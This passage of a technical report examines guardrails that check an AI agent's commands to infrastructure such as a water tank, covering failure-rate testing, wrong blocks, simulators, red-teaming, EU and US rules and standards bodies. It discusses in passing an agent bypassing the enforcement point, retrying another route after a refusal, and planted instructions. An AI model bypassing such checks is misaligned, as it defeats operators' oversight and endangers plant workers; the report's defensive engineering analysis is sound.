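| Failure probability to rule out | Hazardous commands to block without a miss |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 74 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

For 99% confidence, the factor is 4.6 instead of 3. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) show this for the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*.

The earlier calculation allowed 0.02 of the tank's 0.04 limit for misjudgement, which takes 149 tests to show. The agent that sends 2 million commands a year needs a guardrail with a failure probability of at most 0.0002, which takes about 15,000 tests.

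Only hazardous commands count towards these numbers. They occur at the tank at a rate of 0.5 a year, so waiting for 74 would take 148 years. Engineers therefore have to create them.

Good guardrails also often fail this test. One with a true failure probability of 0.02, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing 74 tests without a miss. A supplier might be tempted to restart the count until a run has no misses, which would make the 95% confidence level meaningless. A fairer plan would allow one miss from the start, which requires 117 tests.

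### When the agent or the model changes

Ladkin and Littlewood set strict conditions for this arithmetic. The results must be independent, the failure probability must stay constant, and the test inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the inputs in future use. Testers must also detect every failure.

Most of these conditions may not hold for AI agents. An agent may base its next command on a refusal, so the second result depends on the first. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that agents keep state and adapt, so an evaluation has to cover behavior over time. For a guardrail, it might be better to count a whole episode as one test, from the agent's first request until it gives up or succeeds. The 50 copies of one bad command in the earlier example would then count once.

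A model update can change the failure probability even when nobody touches the guardrail. Suppose the guardrail misses 1% of hazardous setpoints and 30% of hazardous requests to close an outlet. If 5% of the old model's hazardous commands concern outlets, the overall failure probability is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0245

If the share rises to 20% with the new model, the result is 0.068, which exceeds the limit of 0.04 even though the guardrail passed its test with the old model. The utility could repeat the test after every update, but it is probably better to test each kind of command separately. Separate tests would have shown the 30% from the start, and an engineer could have fixed the problem.

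### Wrongly blocked commands

The tank's specification allows 52 wrong blocks a year, a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. That sounds low, but with only 0.5 hazardous commands a year, a guardrail that stops 96% of them makes 0.48 correct blocks. The share of blocks that are correct is

0.48 / (0.48 + 52) ≈ 0.009

Fewer than one in a hundred of the guardrail's blocks stops a hazardous command. For half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly block only about one command every two years. The proportion is low mainly because hazardous commands are rare, so a more capable judge helps only if it cuts false alarms about a hundredfold.

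Protective relays on the grid are easier to assess because real faults are common. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) reports 1,223 protection system operations on the western North American grid in the last quarter of 2025, and 53 misoperations, a rate of 4.3%. Six of the 53 were failures to trip, or slow trips, during a fault. WECC regards these as more severe than unnecessary trips, because the fault stays on the system until more distant equipment clears it. But unnecessary trips are "by far the leading category" of misoperation in the North American data, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*.

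Wrong blocks are easy to measure because harmless commands arrive all day. If the guardrail blocks none of 598 harmless commands, its rate of wrong blocks is below 0.5% with 95% confidence, under the same assumptions as before. The tank's agent sends that many in about 22 days.

The utility should also record the consequences of each wrong block. Most might take an operator a few minutes to sort out, but one that keeps the tank from filling before a hot afternoon could do more harm than all the others that year combined.

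### Simulators, real controllers and shadow operation

A simulator replaces the plant with a software model. Engineers can send it thousands of hazardous commands and flood the simulated tank as often as they like, so it suits the 149 tests of judgement. But the same people often write both the simulator and the guardrail's limits. If they believe the valve closes in 10 seconds when it takes 30, the guardrail will still pass every test.

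A more realistic test connects the real guardrail and a real PLC to a simulated tank. The PLC receives electrical signals that imitate the level sensor, and its output drives a simulated valve. Engineers can unplug a cable, stop a clock or send 100 commands at once, and measure how long the equipment takes to respond. The longest delays matter more than the median that most papers report. With its language model, AgentTrust took a median of about 1.5 seconds to decide, so it would exceed the tank's one-second limit more than half the time. Engineers still have to measure the real valve's travel time on site.

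Shadow operation extends audit mode to the whole guardrail, which logs its decisions on live commands without enforcing them. This is the best way to measure wrong blocks, and it shows whether readings arrive late or with the wrong units. It shows little about misses, because a year may pass without a hazardous command. The agent also never receives a refusal, so the test can't show whether it would try another route after one. Because the enforcement point stays idle, a fault there could go unnoticed for months.

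A short live test can fill part of that gap. Staff close a hand valve upstream of the inlet, feed the guardrail a false high reading, and use the agent's account to request more water. The inlet should stay shut, but if it opens, the closed hand valve keeps water from flowing.

These tests include an attacker only if someone plays that role, which is called red-teaming. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a NIST programme that treats red-teaming as a separate level of evaluation, between model testing and field testing with users. A simulator, or a PLC connected to a simulated tank, would suit red-teaming better than a live plant.

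### Proof, testing and operating records

A formal proof can cover every case in a model of the system, including those that a random test would almost never reach. For a small guardrail with fixed rules, a computer can try every case. With level readings from 0 to 5.00 metres in steps of a centimetre, and 40 possible commands, there are 501 × 40 = 20,040 cases. Adding the age of the reading, from 0 to 60 seconds, gives about 1.2 million, which is still manageable. A language model has too many possible inputs to check this way. Even for a small guardrail, the result holds only for the rules as written, and would not reveal a wrong limit, a sensor wired to the wrong tank or a command nobody listed.

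Testing covers the actual software and wiring, but only a sample of cases. People tend to trust operating records too much because they come from the real plant. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function because it has run for about 100 million hours without failing in that function. The calculation for 95% confidence requires only 30 million hours, but they still reject the argument because the client can't show that future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones.

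Software can also rely on conditions that its developer hasn't noticed. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

A guardrail's record also leaves out many misses, because they cause no visible failure. If the guardrail allows a dangerous setpoint while the town happens to be using a lot of water, the tank doesn't overflow and nobody records a failure. Someone would have to review a sample of allowed commands to find such cases.

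Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that statistical evidence and knowledge of the software's internal design are each rarely enough alone. For the tank, a utility could check the fixed rules exhaustively, test the equipment and the timing, and use operating records to measure coverage and wrong blocks. Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which anyone had adequately demonstrated to assessors that software had the reliability its safety function requires.

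### What a conformity test leaves to the site

If the common interface existed, a laboratory could test whether a product follows it. The laboratory might deliver an approval two seconds after it expired, repeat a sequence number, or add an essential field that the product doesn't recognise. A conforming product should refuse to act each time. One laboratory could test each version of a product once, and every buyer could rely on the result.

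But a decision point that approved every command could also pass, as long as its replies were correctly formed. The test also can't show whether 4.5 metres is the right limit, whether "tank-3-inlet" refers to the correct valve, or whether the agent can bypass the enforcement point.

Experience with grid protection suggests how much can go wrong on site. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), from a regional reliability body in the United States, counts a protection system as misoperating if it fails to act, acts late or acts when not required. From 2020 to 2024, human errors caused 39% of misoperations. These were errors in settings, logic or design, or equipment left in the wrong state. For example, staff had left test switches open or put settings in the wrong relay. Equipment faults caused 44%, and the remaining 17% had unknown or other causes. In WECC's quarter, incorrect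 settings and equipment left in the wrong state accounted for 27 of the 53 misoperations.

A relay could pass every laboratory test and still contribute to the 39%. A utility therefore needs to run its own acceptance test after installation and again whenever someone changes a limit or rewires a sensor.

The same records show the value of counting errors consistently. Misoperations in ReliabilityFirst's region fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024, and the organization credits its quarterly peer reviews with some of the improvement. In Texas, however, the misoperation rate rose from 4.6% in 2024 to 6.0% in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026). No comparable register seems to exist for AI guardrails.

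### NIST's draft evaluation framework

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) may be the closest thing to an official method for evaluating a guardrail's judgement. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published the framework as a draft in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. It covers many types of AI, including agents, and is not specific to guardrails or infrastructure.

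An organization uses the framework to design its own assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon. Events and Tools test the system and produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. (These Blocks have nothing to do with blocked commands.) Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists the four stages, which a water utility might apply like this:

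1. **Articulate and organize:** state the aim, which is to keep AI commands from flooding the pump room.
2. **Define and construct:** choose the measures, such as bypassed commands, misses, wrong blocks and the longest delay, and build tests for each.
3. **Apply and measure:** run the tests in the simulator, with the real PLC and in shadow operation.
4. **Synthesize and interrogate:** decide what the results support and what nobody tested.

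According to Marks, the draft warns that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target, and recommends combining several kinds of evaluation. This would help a utility that might otherwise accept a supplier's block rate as sufficient. But the draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass, so two utilities could each complete a TEVV-Athlon on the same guardrail, choose different measures and reach opposite conclusions. To compare two guardrails, a buyer would still need an agreed set of hazardous commands, number of tests and limit on wrong blocks.

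## What do laws and regulators already require?

No law on AI in infrastructure seems to require a check before each AI action. Most binding rules require risk management, records and a person who can step in, and much of the more specific guidance is not binding. The closest requirement is a US nuclear rule that predates modern AI and doesn't mention it.

### Advice from the cyber security agencies

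The most detailed official text on AI in operational technology is probably the December 2025 guidance from CISA, Australia's cyber agency and their partners. The guidance is voluntary. According to its disclaimer, it imposes no requirements and does not change existing legal duties.

The agencies advise limiting active AI control without a person in the loop, citing safety concerns and delays. They add that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI updates control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state to give a person a chance to intervene. This nearly describes a guardrail, but it leaves the operator to decide where the intervention points should be and what the plant does while it waits.

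CISA also tells operators to establish safe operating bounds, mainly to detect when a model has drifted or been attacked. A utility could follow this advice at the water tank with an alarm that sounds when the AI commands a level above 4.5 metres, even though the alarm would not block the command.

The agencies want logs to record the AI's inputs and outputs for later use by investigators, and to identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines. Substation equipment that follows IEC 61850 has no category for AI senders, so a power company would have to add one itself.

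Operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a safety or performance limit. The agencies give no figures. At the tank, a utility might suspend the agent after three blocked commands in an hour and leave the PLC to hold the level at 3.5 metres.

The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They were probably thinking of models that run equipment or advise operators, but a language model used as a guardrail also makes a safety decision when it decides whether a hazardous command may pass. The advice therefore counts against using a language model as the only check. It counts less against a model that can block additional commands but can't override the refusals of fixed rules, although a wrong refusal can also be dangerous.

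The agencies found that current international AI standards are broadly aligned with IT environments. The three documents they recommend, all from the European standards body ETSI, cover cyber security and the data supply chain. A utility that followed all three might protect its AI system well against intruders but still have no limit on how often the system may issue a dangerous command.

A utility can make some of this advice binding through its contracts. CISA suggests requiring suppliers to report any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and to let the operator turn off AI features.

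### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and its main requirements apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists these systems by use, including AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, the date moved because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are still missing.

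AI systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether a new version of the underlying AI model would count as a significant change. A private utility therefore has some reason to install a system before December 2027 and avoid updating it, even if a later version would be safer.

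Whether the Act covers a guardrail depends on the definition of a safety component, which the Omnibus rewrote. Under the new text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as optimisation or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

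An AI guardrail at the tank seems to meet the first test easily, because its purpose is to stop water from flooding a room where people work. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) support this reading, though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists six safety functions from the draft guidelines. These include preventing physical harm by directly protecting the infrastructure, and supervising another system that performs a safety function.

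The draft guidelines add the condition that the operator must be a "critical entity", a status that national governments give under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same guardrail on the same tank would therefore be high-risk at a designated utility but outside the category at a small, undesignated one, even if a flood would injure just as many people.

The supplier's description of a product can also affect whether it counts as high-risk. The draft guidelines exclude AI used solely for cyber security, so a language model sold as a tool for detecting hijacked agents might fall outside the high-risk class, while the same model sold to another customer as protection against overflows might fall inside it. The test of what happens when the component fails should limit the effect of the supplier's description, since a utility that relied on the first product to prevent floods would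 be in danger if it stopped working.

Most guardrails in this field use fixed rules, so they are probably not AI systems under the Act. Its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. Whether the high-risk duties apply would then depend on the AI agent that the guardrail checks.

The European Commission's draft classes an AI system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. That system is a closer match for an agent that adjusts setpoints than the draft's predictive maintenance tool for gas pipelines, which doesn't operate anything. The draft doesn't class the maintenance tool as high-risk, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently. A supplier might use that example to argue that its agent only optimises the tank's level, and that its failure endangers nobody because the guardrail and the safety instrumented system would stop an overflow.

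The agent is therefore probably also covered. If the supplier's argument succeeded, the high-risk rules would not apply to anything at the tank, even though an AI system controlled the water. Adding a language model as a second judge would then trigger the rules, so the extra protection would bring compliance costs. A regulator could avoid this by treating the agent and its guardrail as one system.

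Some of the draft examples are hard to tell apart. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution or shutdowns, but not if it detects them so that an operator can check them, because it then only "enriches" the decision. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reads the draft as making the system's intended purpose the only test, so human involvement would not settle the matter. A guardrail that warns an operator and leaves the decision to them could be classified either way.

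### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

The main technical duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. A utility that builds its own AI guardrail becomes a provider. The Act lets providers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance without an outside laboratory.

| Duty | Requirement in the Act | Possible meaning for an AI guardrail at the tank |
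|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life; test against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand | Test misses and wrong blocks against the limits in the specification |
| Logging (Article 12) | Record events automatically | Record the command, the level reading, its age and the decision |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Let the shift supervisor override a block |
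| Accuracy, robustness and cyber security (Article 15) | Cope with errors and faults; resist attacks | Handle old readings and planted instructions |

The Act sets no numerical limits, so the provider chooses its own threshold for Article 9 and would have to justify it as appropriate for the system's purpose. The threshold could be the tank's limit of 4 failures in 100 hazardous commands or a much weaker one.

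Human oversight needs the most care when the AI system is the guardrail. Article 14 calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. This is simple enough for the agent, which stops sending commands while the PLC takes over. But if staff stop the guardrail and commands then go through unchecked, the plant becomes more dangerous. A guardrail that fails closed avoids this, at least where blocking a command does no harm.

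The Act requires that people can override the output where this is appropriate and proportionate, so the specification can still limit who may do so and for how long. Time under override also counts towards the guardrail's failure limit.

None of these duties requires a decision on each command before it is carried out. A provider could meet Article 14 with a screen, a trained operator and a stop button, and the agent could still open an inlet before the operator had read the screen. For AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it, but the Act has no comparable rule for water, gas or electricity.

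### Sector regulators and Montana

NERC writes reliability standards for the North American grid, and in the United States they become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Neither body seems to have adopted a binding standard on AI control. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC has released a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but NERC white papers are not binding. FERC's most prominent recent AI-related work concerns the electricity that data centres consume.

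Existing standards still apply to a utility that uses AI. CIP-010 requires utilities to authorise and document certain changes to the software and configuration of their more important control systems. That requirement could apply when an AI agent installs new software, but not when it sends an ordinary command, such as opening a breaker. PER-003 requires certified operators in the control rooms that run the transmission grid, but they don't have to approve every command that software sends.

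Where grid operators have described their current practice, it is cautious. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that gives operators recommendations in real time. ERCOT is not a regulator, and its paper sets no rules for anyone else.

Nuclear rules are stricter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets only licensed operators manipulate a reactor's controls. Other equipment that can affect the reactor's power may be operated only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. An AI agent holds no licence, so it would at least need an operator's consent to adjust such equipment. This consent requirement is the closest of these rules to a check before each action, but it does not specify what the operator must check. The details may change because a 2025 executive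 order told the NRC to revise its regulations.

British nuclear licences require operators to control any modification that may affect safety. This requirement, like the NRC's rules on plant changes, applies when engineers install or alter an AI system, and one approval could cover millions of later commands. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint, non-binding advice, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It bases the care an AI system needs on the consequences of its failure and its degree of autonomy.

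A 2018 federal law requires American water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their systems, including their automated systems, and to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency every five years that they have done so. The law doesn't mention AI, but an agent that sets tank levels is clearly part of an automated system. A utility could comply by describing the risk of an overflow and planning its response, without installing a guardrail.

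Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 explicitly addresses AI control of infrastructure, though it mainly restricts the government's power to limit private computing. It requires anyone who uses AI to control a critical facility, in whole or in part, to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The deployer writes the policy after deploying the system, so the AI could be running the facility before the policy exists. The Act doesn't require a check on individual commands.

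| Text | Binding? | Closest provision to a check before each action |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's guidance | No | Advice to limit active AI control without a person in the loop |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for infrastructure | A person can override or stop the system |
| NERC's standards | Yes | Authorisation of software and configuration changes |
| NRC's rules on reactor controls | Yes | A licensed operator acts or consents |
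| US water law of 2018 | Yes | Periodic risk assessment |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Yes | Risk management policy |

### What an operator may have to prove

Suppose the agent tries to open the inlet when the tank is nearly full, the guardrail approves, the safety system fails, and the flood injures a worker. Investigators would want to know what the agent proposed, which level reading the guardrail used, and why it approved. They would also ask who last changed the limit and whether anyone on shift could have stopped the agent in time.

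In the EU, if the agent or the guardrail were classed as high-risk, the utility would have to show that it had followed the provider's instructions, assigned trained people to oversee the system, monitored it and kept its logs. The provider would have to show its risk analysis and test results. After a serious incident, the provider could not alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation until it had informed the authorities. It would normally have 15 days to report the incident, but only two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. For comparison, OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach.

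A fixed-rule guardrail might not be subject to any of these duties itself. But if the agent is high-risk, the guardrail's log may be the best evidence that the utility controlled the agent. Only the guardrail can record what reached the valve, since the agent's own log shows just what it requested.

In the United States, an operator would mostly be subject to older law, such as the rules for its sector and the general duty to take reasonable care. CISA's guidance is voluntary, but an injured worker's lawyer could present it as evidence of what a careful utility would have done. A utility that let an agent control the inlet alone would then need a good explanation for rejecting the agencies' advice. A guardrail with a written specification and test records would be a large part of that explanation.

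The legal minimum for keeping records may be too short for this purpose. The EU Act requires a utility to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. At the tank, a hazardous command arrives about once every two years, so a six-month log would contain an average of 0.25 such commands. A utility that deleted older entries could show what happened on the day of the flood but would have little evidence that the guardrail had stopped a hazardous command before.

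## Which standards bodies could define it?

No single standards body seems able to define the whole guardrail. The engineers who understand overflows and blackouts mostly work through industrial bodies such as the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), while the people who write interfaces for AI agents mostly work through software foundations.

In industrial plants, knowledge is similarly divided. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company. In the survey, 26% of AI deployments in operation could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents were unsure about another 26%. These setups typically combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment. According to Michael Hoffman, who wrote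 the survey report, no single party documents whether the combination can send commands.

Hoffman recommends rejecting values outside equipment limits, capping how fast values can change, flagging unusual values, and requiring a person to approve safety-related changes. These checks are close to a guardrail, but his advice is not binding, and each plant would still have to invent its own messages and limits.

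### Six tests for each body

The table rates each body's knowledge of physical hazards, skill in software interfaces, current work, legal weight, speed and openness. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Body | Physical hazards | Software interfaces | Relevant work | Legal weight | Speed | Who may take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC TC 65 and its subcommittee 65A | Strong | Good, for plant equipment | Third edition of IEC 61508 | High | Slow | Experts named by national committees |
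| International Society of Automation (ISA) | Strong | Some | Process safety and industrial security | High in the US | Slow | Individuals, including non-members |
| NAMUR | Strong, for process plants | Some | NE 178 and NE 194 | Low | Medium | Companies that run process plants |
| OPC Foundation | Some | Strong | OPC UA and its industry extensions | Low until IEC adopts a text | Medium | Members |
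| Open Process Automation Forum | Good | Good | Interchangeable control equipment | Low | Medium | Member organisations |
| ASTM F38 | Strong, for aircraft | Little | F3269 | Some, in aviation | Medium | Anyone who joins ASTM |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Little | Some | TS 22440, with subcommittee 65A | Medium | Slow | Experts named by national bodies |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Little | Little | Standards for the EU AI Act | Very high in the EU | Slow | Mainly European national delegations |
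| ETSI's committee on securing AI | Little | Good | Cyber security of AI | Some | Medium | ETSI's member organisations |
| OpenID Foundation | Little | Strong | AuthZEN | Low | Fast | Contributors who sign an agreement; members vote |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) project | Little | Strong | Interceptors | None | Fast for software, uncertain for interceptors | Anyone may propose; maintainers decide |
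| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Little | Strong | A possible group on agent protocols | Low | Medium | Any individual |
| NIST | Good | Good | Infrastructure profile, agent initiative, control overlays | Voluntary, sometimes binding through contracts | Medium | Anyone may comment; NIST decides |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because a standards body's speed can't make up for not understanding the hazard. A software foundation could publish a well-designed message format in a year and still leave out the age of the water level reading.

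### The industrial bodies

IEC's technical committee 65 (TC 65) covers industrial measurement, control and automation. Its subcommittee 65A writes IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, and other subcommittees handle industrial networks and OPC UA. TC 65's standards therefore already provide a method for setting a guardrail's failure limit and much of what is required for the equipment link.

IEC 61508 is also a "basic safety publication", so other IEC committees have to take it into account when they write standards for the equipment they cover. Adding a clause on AI commands to IEC 61508 could therefore influence standards in many fields, including machinery and process plants.

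The third edition is already at the voting stage, though, so a new subject would probably have to wait for a fourth. TC 65 could instead write a separate technical specification, which IEC uses for subjects still under development and which is easier to approve than a full standard.

TC 65 also doesn't cover IEC 61850, the standard for substations, which belongs to a different committee, TC 57. TC 65 could define how a guardrail reports that it has failed, but TC 57 would need to define what a failed guardrail should do with a circuit breaker.

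ISA drafts much of the IEC 62443 security series and has a committee on safety instrumented systems. Individuals can join its committees without being ISA members, which makes it easier to take part in than IEC. In 2000 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, recognised ISA's standard for safety instrumented systems as good engineering practice. A plant that ignored the standard then had to be able to defend its alternative, though no law required it to follow the standard. A guardrail standard from ISA could gain force in the same way.

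NAMUR has come closest to a working procedure for outside requests, at least for process plants. Its members run plants, so suppliers can't shape the requirements around their own products, but the companies building AI agents are mostly absent too. NAMUR is also slower than you might expect from an informal body. Its recommendation NE 178 came out more than six years after the first demonstrators.

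The OPC Foundation is better placed to turn such a procedure into messages. It regularly works with industry associations on companion specifications, which define how OPC UA represents a particular kind of equipment. A companion specification for guardrails could define standard fields for a proposed setpoint, the decision and the reason for it. Someone else would still need to determine which setpoints are dangerous.

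The Open Process Automation Forum, part of the industry consortium The Open Group, wants plant owners to be able to combine control hardware and software from different suppliers. Its standard, O-PAS, mostly selects existing standards, including OPC UA, and specifies how to use them together. That experience is well suited to defining a guardrail, whose parts are also spread across several standards. The forum could require every controller in an O-PAS system to accept AI commands only from an enforcement point. Plant owners could then include that requirement in their purchase contracts, but it would not apply to the many plants with older control systems.

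ASTM's committee F38 covers unmanned aircraft, so rules for waterworks are outside its scope. But another committee could use F38's run-time assurance practice as a template, keeping the division into monitor, switch and fallback and replacing the aviation requirements with its own.

### The AI bodies

SC 42 is the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. Its members know how models behave and how developers test them, but they write standards for every use of AI, including hiring and medicine. They work with subcommittee 65A in a joint group on functional safety, which is responsible for TR 5469 and TS 22440. This joint group probably has the best combination of AI and hazard expertise of any existing group. Its current documents cover how to justify the safety of a system that contains AI, but don't define messages between an agent and a guardrail.

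The European organisations CEN and CENELEC, which work on AI through their joint committee JTC 21, have more legal weight. In 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards in ten areas, including risk management, record keeping, human oversight and cyber security. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the parts of the AI Act it covers. Without a harmonised standard, the provider has to show for itself that it complies.

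A harmonised standard on human oversight could therefore do more to spread guardrails in Europe than voluntary recommendations. It might, for instance, list a check before each action as an accepted way to let a person stop a high-risk system. But JTC 21's standards have to suit systems that rank job applicants as well as those that fill tanks, so they are unlikely to include valve closing times. They would also apply mainly to the agent, since a guardrail with fixed rules is probably not an AI system under the Act.

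The committee is also late, as the Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure, partly by letting some drafts skip the final formal vote, so that the main standards could be ready by the end of 2026. Adding guardrails to the programme now could delay it further, so a supplement for infrastructure seems more realistic.

ETSI, which began as Europe's telecommunications standards body, has a committee on securing AI. Companies join ETSI directly rather than through national delegations, which helps it move faster. The committee could specify how to protect a guardrail's settings and sign its decisions. It has much less to contribute on whether a particular limit, such as 4.5 metres, is right.

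### The software bodies

The OpenID Foundation already has a final standard for the decision link, called AuthZEN. The foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification* (2025) gives the approval timetable. The public review ran from 23 October to 22 December 2025, and the vote ended on 6 January 2026, 75 days after the review began. The working group had started about two years earlier, which is a fairer measure of its speed.

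An engineer at a utility could take part fairly easily. Governments, companies, non-profits and individuals can join the foundation and vote. Anyone who wants the working group to act on a comment has to sign a contribution agreement, which reduces the risk of later patent claims.

The OpenID Foundation seems to have few such engineers now. In its reply to a NIST request for information on agents, the foundation (2026) says its members include people from technology companies, financial institutions and security vendors, along with independent researchers, who work daily with identity systems. That experience is excellent for deciding whether an AI agent has permission to open a valve, but it doesn't help in judging whether opening the valve is safe.

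The foundation's rules also bar revisions to a final specification, so nobody can now fix AuthZEN 1.0's rule that receivers ignore fields they don't recognise. An extension can't easily fix it either. If a plant adds a field meaning "refuse this request unless you understand the age of the reading", a decision point built for version 1.0 won't recognise it and will ignore both that field and the age.

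The working group could avoid this by giving plant requests their own web address. An older decision point would not have that address and would return an error. The enforcement point would treat the error as a refusal and block the command, instead of allowing it on the basis of incomplete information. The group could write this as a separate profile for physical equipment without changing version 1.0.

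The MCP project would be the natural place to define how a guardrail intercepts an agent's tool calls. In December 2025, Anthropic transferred the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, so that no single AI company would own it. The Agentic AI Foundation funds and hosts the project, but the project's maintainers still make the technical decisions.

The charter of the Model Context Protocol's working group on interceptors calls for an accepted proposal, reference software in at least two programming languages, and a common program that runs interceptors beside existing servers without altering them. That program could suit a utility that is reluctant to modify its SCADA gateway. But none of these goals concerns physical equipment, and the charter excludes the internal workings of each client's own hooks. Even if the group succeeds, a plant will have to check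 for itself that an agent can't bypass the interceptor.

The IETF is the most open of these bodies because individuals can take part without paying for membership. Its web and encryption protocols already carry much of the traffic that a guardrail would use. If the group on agent protocols goes ahead, it could define how an agent proves its identity and how a receiver detects an altered approval. The IETF has no expertise in pump rooms and would rightly reject a request to standardise tank levels.

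Open membership doesn't guarantee that everyone takes part. Sending an engineer to a committee one day a week for three years takes about 150 working days. A large automation supplier can spare that time, but a small water works with four technical staff probably can't. Unless someone pays for operators' time, suppliers will write most of any guardrail standard.

### NIST

NIST is the only body in the table with current work on all three of AI, agents and operational technology. Unlike IEC, it mostly publishes guidance and brings other organisations together. Its information technology laboratory calls itself a "neutral convener" on NIST's programme page.

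An executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies, including NIST, to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies that federal law defines as AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, so a simple forecasting model now counts as super intelligence in a NIST document. The other bodies in the table still write "AI", so anyone comparing their texts with NIST's has to treat the two terms as equivalent.

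#### The infrastructure profile

In April 2026 NIST announced a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. A profile applies NIST's general framework for managing AI risk to one field. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* describes that framework as voluntary and notes that it is being revised, so it may change before the profile is finished.

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) is a short concept note that sets out the plan and covers IT, OT and industrial control systems. It gives eight examples of AI with features that make it more trustworthy. One is an agent that responds to cyber attacks by itself and has tested and verified guardrails. Another is an optimisation system, similar to the agent at the water tank, that degrades gracefully in bad conditions and alerts its human supervisors. Robots and vehicles have "deterministic fail-safe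 controllers", much like the fallback in run-time assurance.

The profile is also meant to address deterministic behavior, fail-safe operation and rigorous testing, and to reconcile definitions across AI and infrastructure. Shared definitions would help because "guardrail" can mean a filter on a chatbot's language or a device that holds back a valve command. The concept note doesn't propose a message format or a limit on failures. Its main practical aim is to help operators tell developers and suppliers what they need. A water utility could use such a profile to ask for a guardrail, but it would still have to write the specification itself.

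No public draft of the profile seems to exist. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on 30 September 2026, still linked to the concept note. NIST published its earlier profile on generative AI in July 2024, about nine months after a presidential order requested it. At the same pace, the infrastructure profile would appear in early 2027, but the concept note sets no deadline.

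There is still time to influence NIST's profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. NIST's *Concept Note*, the project's web page, invites people from all infrastructure sectors and their suppliers to join a mailing list and an online discussion group. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) adds that the standards community can propose documents the profile should align with. NAMUR's members could suggest NE 178, and the OpenID Foundation could suggest AuthZEN, which would take far less work than starting a new standard.

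#### The agent initiative

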